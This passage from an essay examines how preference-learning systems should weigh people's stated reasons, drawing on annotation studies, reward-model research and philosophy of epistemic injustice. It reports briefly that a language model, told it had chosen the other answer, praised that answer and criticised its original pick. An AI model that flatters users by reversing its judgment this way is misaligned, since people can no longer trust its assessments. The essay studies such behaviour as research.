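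With the survival probabilities in the table, offering the fact and observing the response lowers the expected loss to 0.24. This is worthwhile if the added burden is less than 0.32, about a third of the loss from serving one error. The burden is mostly time, since a debunking conversation takes minutes and an ordinary comparison takes seconds. Offering facts to every annotator would make sense only for high-stakes judgments. It would take less time to offer them to a random sample of the people who give a particular reason, and use the result to estimate p for everyone else who gives it.

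### Guessing the reason without asking

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, gave GPT-4o a question, two answers and an annotator's choice, and had it infer what had probably led to the choice. It picked one feature under each of five headings: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Under style, for example, it could pick clarity, conciseness, format, vividness or consistency. The researchers turned the features into written instructions and trained a chatbot with them, so that it wouldn't drift towards whichever feature was most popular. On a standard test of chatbot answers, the trained model's win rate was 7.66 points higher than the starting model's, a gain 2.11 points larger than a rival method's.

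That gain is evidence that the features were useful for training, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had found the annotators' own reasons. A language model can argue for either answer. In an example from Wu, DeepSeek-V3 chose one answer and called the other "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had chosen the other, it praised that answer and criticised its original choice. A model that guesses the most plausible reason is like Nisbett and Wilson's well-informed stranger. It may often be right when the reason is clarity or length, but if someone supports the death penalty, it would have to choose between deterrence and desert, which are both plausible.

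Guesses about why a chooser preferred an answer are easier to check when the chooser is a program. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model suggest features that might explain a reward model's preference, and requires each to be something that a small edit could add or remove. To test whether the reward model favoured an answer for its confident tone, a researcher can make the answer sound less confident and score it again. Annotators could judge edited answers in the same way. This would work for tone or length, but not for an annotator's belief about deterrence, because that belief isn't in the text and can't be edited out.

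### Training on written reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the justifications that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3 to train a reward model that critiques two answers before naming the better one. Such models often pick the right answer for a bad reason, since there are only two to choose from. In 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer that the annotators preferred, its critique did not match theirs.

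The researchers therefore gave the model a base reward for picking the preferred answer, and a bonus if its main arguments overlapped enough with the annotator's. A wrong pick earned nothing, whatever its arguments. Few datasets contain written justifications, so they also trained a second model to predict the bonus where there were none. Without the bonus, the smaller of their two models averaged 61.6% on seven tests of how well it predicted preferences. They report 64.8% with it, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain was probably about two points.

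Written reasons must therefore carry some information about choices that the choices alone don't supply. Most of these comparisons depend on things annotators can point to, like factual mistakes and unanswered questions. The method treats the annotator's critique as the true reason, which is riskier on a subject like capital punishment. If annotators mark down an answer because of its politics but write that it is inaccurate, the model gets its bonus for writing the same thing and learns the rationalization along with the preference.

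### Letting people edit the inference

A learner could instead show people what it has inferred and let them correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues first had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then reduce those reasons to ten dimensions, such as privacy and respect for tradition in moral dilemmas. Each participant then made 20 choices. In two versions of the experiment, the screen showed three inferences after every choice, for example that the person likes emotional films. Participants either kept or removed each inference, or regraded it on a five-level scale.

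| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from keeping or removing inferences | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Gain in accuracy from regrading inferences | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

People's edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated. Using the ten dimensions, a reasonable list of possible motives, helped more than the edits did. It raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using ten random directions in the model's data.

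Participants preferred the edited profiles to the unedited ones in all four cases, including the one where editing films had not improved predictions. Person B might similarly approve the inference "You want to save lives", since it sounds good and Wu's annotators usually accepted a swapped answer as their own choice. Showing him the alternatives side by side, including "You think murderers deserve it", would at least give him the chance to recognise his own reason.

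### Interviewing people about their values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get past slogans by having GPT-4 interview people. They define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may want it to be open and to feel intimate, but only the intimacy is a value on this definition. A learner that could reliably tell these criteria apart would know which parts of a judgment come from L and r, and which depend on a belief.

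In one study, 500 Americans said how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant replied with a rule or a slogan, the interviewer asked what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. The interviewer then checked that the answers weren't merely means to something else and wrote them up as a short "values card", which the participant could edit. The process took a median of 15 minutes. Almost everyone (97%) ended up with a card, including people who began with "Abortion is murder", and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. People who started with more ideological statements felt just as well represented.

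An interviewer would probably ask a death penalty supporter who cited deterrence what deterrence is for. Person A would say that it saves lives. Person B might say so too, but a question about a time he had wanted someone punished could reveal that he cares about people getting the punishment they deserve. The interview would still not show whether either of them would stop supporting the death penalty on learning that it doesn't deter, because a values card records what people care about, not what they believe. Feeling well represented is also weak evidence of accuracy, as the film profiles showed. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to the language model's own biases.

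### Comparing the options

| What the learner does | Cost | Main way it fails | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the reason at face value | None | Overrides Person B's value | Carlsmith's sentencing studies, where stated justifications didn't match the sentences |
| Ignores the reason | None | Serves Person A's error | The estate tax experiment, where one fact changed many people's views |
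| Models the speaker | Someone must measure the probabilities | A wrong model can do worse than ignoring the reason | *Human irrationality* |
| Asks the counterfactual question | One more question | People mispredict themselves or reject the hypothetical | Royzman's interviews about Julie and Mark |
| Offers the fact and watches | Minutes per person | People distrust the source, or the conversation changes more than the belief | The debunking conversations about conspiracy theories |
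| Shows the inferred preference for editing | Seconds per choice | People approve profiles that predict no better | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
| Guesses the feature behind the choice | Computing time | Names the most plausible reason | Kim and colleagues, who tested the trained chatbot's answers |
| Trains on written reasons | Annotators' writing time | Learns rationalizations | The HelpSteer3 training experiment |
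| Interviews people about values | About 15 minutes per person | People may approve a flattering summary | Klingefjord and colleagues, who measured satisfaction |

Several of these approaches work better together. A learner could ignore reasons on subjects where they wouldn't affect what it does, ask one more question where they might, and save the facts and the longer conversations for cases where the answer would change an important decision. The next section discusses whether estimating someone's sincerity wrongs them.

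### Are the probabilities just assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to this calculation too. The figures 0.9 and 0.7 describe how people with particular values talk, and nobody can check them against choices alone without already knowing who holds which values. On this objection, the formula still depends on the learner's normative assumptions.

The learner doesn't need exact figures. If a wrong correction is three times as bad as a missed one and the starting odds are even, it should correct the judgments only if B's chance of citing deterrence is below 0.3, so estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same decision. Experiments can narrow the range further. Suppose researchers show good evidence to 1,000 supporters who had cited deterrence, and 506 of them go on supporting the death penalty. If 20% of people like A and 90% of people like B keep their support, then 56% of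 the group are like A. If everyone like A gives it up and everyone like B keeps it, the figure is 49%. Both figures are below the 75% needed to justify a correction, so the learner should leave the judgments alone.

But if people like A keep their support 40% of the time, the same result implies that 79% of the group are like A, and the learner should correct them. Measuring beliefs again would identify those who were never persuaded, but the learner would still have to assume something about how common stubbornness is. No experiment can determine the cost ratio either, so whoever builds the learner has to choose it and should say what they chose.

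### Does offering facts change the person?

Offering a fact is supposed to change only d, the belief. But it may also change L or r, the person's values, and then the learner is measuring values it helped to create. Suppose a conversation about deterrence lowers Person B's weight on desert from 2 to 1, perhaps because it also mentioned people who were executed and later proved innocent. His chance of supporting the death penalty falls from 88% to 73%, and the learner mistakes him for Person C.

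Other ways of asking carry the same risk. Klingefjord's participants said the interview gave them a better idea of what was important to them, which could mean they had discovered a value or had just formed one. Wu thinks that annotators' preferences are partly constructed by the way a task elicits them, and suggests having people commit to explicit criteria before they choose.

Researchers can detect some of these changes. They can offer the fact to a randomly chosen half of a group, then give everyone a task that depends on desert but not on deterrence, such as Carlsmith's sentencing decisions. If the informed half gives milder sentences, the conversation changed more than their factual beliefs. The learner can then fall back on the judgments it recorded beforehand, or show people their earlier and later judgments and ask which they stand by.

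Trusting only people whose answers never change would be a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful. They were trying to identify people who answer without holding a view. If a learner applied the same filter to answers from before and after a factual correction, it would discard Person A, who changed sides because of the correction, and keep Person B.

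## Whether doubting people's reasons disrespects them

When a speaker says he supports capital punishment "because it deters murder," a learner may correctly calculate a 56% chance that his support really depends on deterrence. The speaker might still feel insulted, because he made an argument about capital punishment and the learner responded by estimating something about him. If he is right to object, the learner has shown him epistemic disrespect, meaning that it has wronged him as a knower or reasoner.

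### The charge

1. When someone offers a reason, the listener owes them engagement with it, by either accepting it or answering it.
2. A system that treats a stated reason as a symptom explains why the person gave it and doesn't answer it.
3. So the system wrongs the person.

The usual terms for this question come from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 distinguished two attitudes towards other people. We normally take a participant attitude, in which we resent people when they disregard us, feel grateful when they are kind, and argue with them. We can also take an objective attitude and see a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought that someone whose attitude is wholly objective can only pretend to reason with the other person. According to Open University teaching material, he considered the objective attitude appropriate towards people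 who aren't fully responsible for their actions, such as children or addicts. A competent adult may therefore find it demeaning. But philosophers widely regard Strawson's account as incomplete, as Beglin (2024) notes in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*.

*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) extends Strawson's idea from how we treat people to what we believe about them. It uses a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, set after the disappearance of Marge's fiancé, Dickie. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring she gave Dickie, and she shows it to Dickie's father as evidence against Ripley. He replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He could have tried to explain how Ripley got the ring, but he only explains why Marge is suspicious. Marušić and White think that he wrongs her mainly by refusing to reason with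 her, and that this refusal leads him to misjudge the evidence.

The learner's 56% resembles another of Marušić and White's examples, in which your partner has betrayed your trust and promises not to do it again. You could believe the promise, distrust it, or predict from your partner's character and circumstances that there is a 60% chance they will keep it. Marušić and White argue that this prediction rules out believing your partner, because you are settling the question by the facts.

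### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007. One form of it is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. Her definition excludes mistakes that don't come from prejudice, even careless ones. So a learner that equally doubted everyone who cited deterrence would not commit testimonial injustice, even if its doubts were often mistaken.

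A learner could disrespect people if its doubts depended on who was speaking. For example, its designers might think, without evidence, that villagers are less candid than townspeople. The learner might then assume that people like Person B, who care only about desert, cite deterrence 20% of the time if they live in a town and 70% if they live in a village, while people like Person A, who care only about saving lives, cite it 90% of the time in both places. If the two types are equally common, the learner would give someone who cites deterrence an 82% chance of meaning it in a town and a 56% chance in a village. If researchers had measured these figures, Fricker's definition wouldn't apply, though a villager might still resent being judged by her neighbours' behaviour.

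Prejudice can also enter without anyone choosing the figures. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that generative models learn prejudices from the web and repeat them to huge audiences, who may trust the output over the people it misrepresents. They call this amplified testimonial injustice. They don't discuss preference learners, but a learner that used a language model to guess why villagers support the death penalty could pick up the model's prejudices.

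In this example, the learner's distrust protects the villagers' judgments. If the learner corrects a judgment only when it is at least 75% sure that the person is like A, it will correct the townspeople's judgments but not the villagers'. A townsman like Person B will lose the policy he wants because the learner believed his reason. Disbelief does more harm when the reason supports a request. For example, a tenant who asks for a ground-floor flat because stairs hurt her knees may get nothing from a housing officer who thinks people like her exaggerate.

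### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Even if a learner avoids prejudice and is right about Person B, Person B might still have a complaint. Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, argues that even a true and well-supported belief can wrong the person it is about. In one film, Sherlock Holmes correctly infers from the young Watson's shoes, finger and lapel that Watson comes from the north, has a doctor for a father, writes a lot and likes custard tarts. Watson tells him there's no need to be rude. Basu thinks people dislike Holmes's deductions because he studies people as objects to predict and manage.

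Marušić and White set out two difficulties for this view. First, a belief's hurtfulness has no bearing on whether it is true, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for rejecting the belief. Second, if a belief wrongs someone only when the evidence doesn't support it, saying that it wrongs them adds nothing to the ordinary rule of following the evidence.

Marušić and White reply that there is more than one sound way to form a belief. They rely on the philosopher Tyler Burge, who holds that we may accept what a rational person tells us unless we have a special reason for doubt. In his view, we don't first need evidence that people of that type are reliable. If trusting the person and relying on such evidence are both legitimate, morality can require us to believe the person without requiring us to reason badly.

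This reply is weaker when people are explaining their own motives. The shoppers chose stockings by position, and the annotators defended answers they had rejected, which gives a listener some reason to doubt anyone's account of a choice. But people who chose between homes reported quite accurately what had mattered to them. General evidence like this justifies some caution about a speaker's account, but not dismissing it.

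Other philosophers reject the idea that beliefs can wrong people. The article *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* accepts that some beliefs seem to wrong people, but denies that they do. Stephen Darwall, whom Basu discusses, holds that what we should believe ultimately depends on how the world is, whatever our relationship to the people concerned.

A preference learner can act on part of Basu's concern without settling this dispute. *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu 2021) distinguishes doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, from moral encroachment, the idea that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. On one version of moral encroachment, a belief that could seriously wrong someone needs more evidence. A learner could apply this by requiring stronger evidence before concluding that someone has a discreditable motive.

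It is also unclear who would be wronging Person B. The attitudes Strawson describes are ones people hold, and people can choose between arguing with someone and diagnosing them. A fitted formula can't reason with Person B, so it can't refuse to reason with him. If he has a complaint, it is against the people who used the formula when he could expect someone to listen to him.

### What listeners owe to people who give reasons

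Marušić and White present the duty to engage as a default, with exceptions, for people who are reasoning or working together. They imagine a scientist who always has an answer to criticism of his research programme, probably because he can't bear to admit that his life's work has failed. They accept that explaining his answers away might be the right response.

People also doubt each other's reasons every day, often out of kindness. A patient might say she misses her appointments because the buses are unreliable, when she is really afraid of her test results. A nurse who doubts this reason and gently asks whether anything else is worrying her helps her more than a clinic that takes it literally and sends her a better bus timetable, which does nothing about her fear.

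An absolute right to be believed would also protect people who lie. Basu describes Mary, who is cheating on Hannah and acts wounded when Hannah asks whom she has been texting. Mary insists that Hannah would trust her if she really loved her.

A listener can both explain why someone gives a reason and answer the reason itself, though the second step of the charge assumes these are alternatives. A doctor who suspects that a man objects to a vaccine because he fears needles can show him the trial results and also ask how he feels about injections. Basu cites the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who similarly denies that interpreting someone's behaviour causally always rules out engaging with them as a person.

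Whether doubting someone's reasons disrespects them also depends on how the doubter explains what they said. A learner that concludes that Person B cares about desert credits him with a view he could defend. Dickie's father also doubted what Marge said, but he didn't credit her with any reason for saying it, and he treated her as someone with nothing worth answering.

Inferring someone's values from their behaviour is different again, because it doesn't dismiss anything they have said. Marušić and White imagine Alfred, a snob who wrongly assumes Betty's Rolex is a fake because he thinks someone like her couldn't afford one. They find his prejudice offensive but doubt that his mistake about the watch wrongs her, since she hasn't given him any reasons to consider. By the same standard, a learner that infers what drivers like from their routes doesn't have to reply to the drivers.

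The charge of disrespect is most convincing when a learner uses a stated factual reason only as a clue about the speaker. Fricker, following the philosopher Edward Craig, distinguishes an informant, who tells you something, from a source of information, such as a man whose wet coat shows that it is raining. Kay and colleagues describe how Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic investigators later found alarming levels of lead. A learner that had classed the complaints as expressions of distrust in the city council might have been right about the distrust, but it would have missed the lead.

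So a learner should treat "because it deters murder" as both a factual claim and evidence about the speaker. If the speaker cites a study that is new to the learner, the learner should be able to revise its estimate of d, the deterrent effect, as well as its estimate of his motives.

### How good the doubts usually are

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) concludes that debunking, or dismissing someone's view as biased, is often unreasonable. The table applies four debunking strategies he describes to a learner that suspects someone of rationalizing.

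| Ground for suspicion | How a learner might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is wrong | "Executions don't deter, so deterrence can't be her real reason" | Person A is wrong about deterrence and means it |
| The speaker has seen decisive evidence and ignores it | "She has read the research and hasn't changed her mind" | Few disputed questions have decisive evidence |
| Something tends to bias people in the speaker's position | "Her party supports executions, so she needs a respectable reason" | She may be an exception |
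| We are unbiased, so the speaker must be the biased one | "Our team has no stake in this" | People are bad at detecting their own biases |

The third ground can be a good one. In an example Ballantyne takes from David Christensen, you hear a man at a music contest praise Aksel's performance above a better one, and then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that you might have to reconsider if the father were a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. People seldom look for facts like these, because they tend to assume that anyone who disagrees with them is biased. If a woman seems to be citing deterrence to suit her party, a learner should also check for evidence in her favour, such as a record of her opposing the death penalty until she read a study.

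The bias blind spot, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves, is a problem for the fourth ground. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. Even when researchers gave people detailed reports of what others had been thinking, people still attributed more bias to the others than to themselves. In another study, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did.

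Ballantyne compares the problem to flying at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. Rechecking her fuel calculations won't help, because she would be using the same impaired mind, so she needs an oxygen detector. Developers who feel sure that their learner judges motives fairly need a similar independent check, such as the experiment in which researchers correct people's beliefs and see who changes their mind.

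Ballantyne writes about whether to keep an opinion when others disagree. A preference learner has a different task. It also has an advantage over a suspicious neighbour, because its developers can run that experiment.

### Annotators, assistants and decisions made for people

The charge of disrespect is weakest against a statistical model of annotators. The contractors who write justifications for their ratings probably don't expect a reply, and they wouldn't get one even from a learner that took the justifications at face value. Also, an estimate that 44% of the people who cite deterrence are like Person B is not a claim about any particular annotator.

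This changes if a company uses the estimate against individuals, for example by dismissing an annotator because her reasons look like rationalizations. She would then be like the diner in one of Basu's examples. At a restaurant after a philosophy conference, another guest assumes from the diner's skin colour that the diner is a waiter. The guess fits the statistics, since most of the philosophers there are white and more of the staff are not. Basu thinks an apology citing the evidence would miss the point, because the guest should apologise for judging a colleague that way.

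An assistant in conversation is much closer to Dickie's father, because the user is talking to it and expects an answer. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the defaults in the first version included "assume best intentions", "ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "don't try to change anyone's mind". If followed strictly, the last would rule out a conversation designed to correct a belief about deterrence.

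OpenAI's later announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, leaves models more room to challenge users. Models should help users "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda, but should also clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. An assistant could therefore tell a death penalty supporter what the research found, ask whether that matters to him and accept his answer.

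Assistants that act for users have to guess more. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for resolving conflicts between instructions and for cases where the model must fill in details an instruction leaves out. The document also includes a commitment to optimise for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a train, flying is too expensive," and the assistant finds a flight that costs half as much as the train. If it takes his reason literally, it might book the flight and discover that he is terrified of flying. If it guesses that he is afraid, it might book the train without mentioning the fare, and he would lose money if he really was trying to save it. The assistant could instead tell him about the cheaper flight and ask whether he still wants the train. This responds to the reason he gave and lets him choose the train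 without discussing his fears, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whether he was rationalizing.

Person B has the strongest complaint when a system makes a decision for him based on a value it has inferred, because he has to live with any mistake. Kay and colleagues review research on algorithms used in such decisions, including the case of a prisoner whom officials wrongly denied parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will reoffend. He gave human supervisors evidence for his case, but they still kept him in prison. The researchers who studied the case blamed the program's opacity, since people can't easily contest a decision when they don't know how the program reached it.

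Kay and colleagues also discuss hermeneutical injustice, another of Fricker's terms, which occurs when a society lacks the concepts needed to understand some people's experiences. A learner with a fixed list of possible motives can create a small version of this problem. Suppose the list for opponents of a new road contains noise, cost and wildlife, and a woman opposes the road because her family's graves are in its path. The learner will assign her whichever of these motives fits best, and a planner who relies on the learner may offer her a noise barrier.

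In other cases, the system has to decide without the person's help. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient can't ask him what he meant when he once said he'd refuse surgery "because it never works". Since the doctor can't engage with him, she doesn't owe him that, but she does owe him a careful attempt to work out what he cared about, including from what his family remembers.

### Scale and secrecy

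Ordinary doubts also have limited effects because people know many listeners, who make different mistakes. If each of ten acquaintances has an independent 30% chance of misreading Person B, there is only about a 5% chance that more than half of them will. If ten companies use the same model, and it has a 30% chance of misreading him, there is a 30% chance that all ten will misread him.

Marge could protest because Dickie's father insulted her to her face, but Person B can't protest against a hidden estimate. Basu thinks that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody ever reveals it. Someone who rejects that view can still object to secrecy, because it prevents B, who knows the most about B's own life, from pointing out a mistake.

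Being doubted can also hurt some people more than others. Basu argues that members of marginalised groups depend more on others for recognition, since films, news and institutions reassure them less often. An engineer who is comfortable with a system that doubts everyone's motives equally may misjudge how it feels to people whose word others already doubt.

### Remedies

A company could tell people that it estimates how much to trust the reasons they give. A general notice would be easy to provide, though some people would then write whatever reasons they thought would seem credible. Telling individuals what the system has inferred about their motives is harder to do well. Saying "You probably just want revenge" would repeat Holmes's rudeness, so it would be better to offer several possible motives and let people write in another.

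Asking a question seems the most respectful option, but the learner has to be open to the answer. If it asks only to sort people into types like A and B, it is doing what Strawson called pretending to reason. A person who replies that the research is flawed should get a response about the research.

People could also have a right to contest an inferred motive, but that right is worthless if the learner treats every protest as something a rationalizer would say. Suppose the learner gives Person B a 56% chance of being like A, and B insists that deterrence really is his reason. If its model has both types insisting equally often, the estimate stays at 56%. If its model has 80% of people like A insisting and only 40% of the other type, the estimate rises to 72%. Researchers would have to measure these rates, since a developer could otherwise choose figures that make every objection useless.

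Somebody other than the developer should review disputes in which the developer has a stake. Ballantyne points out that college deans and journal editors step aside when they might be biased, and suggests that people need some equivalent when judging bias in others. For example, an outside reviewer could take over when a company's learner infers that the company's critics don't mean what they say.

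Finally, a learner can examine the reasons it agrees with as closely as the ones it doesn't. A learner that looks for rationalization only when a stated reason is false will miss all the true reasons that aren't operative. Suppose that executions don't deter murder, and a woman says she opposes them for that reason. The learner finds that she is right and asks nothing more. But she would oppose executions even if they did deter murder, because she thinks the state should never kill. If new research found a deterrent effect, the learner would wrongly predict that she might change sides. It should have asked her, as it would ask Person B, whether she would still hold her view if the facts were different.
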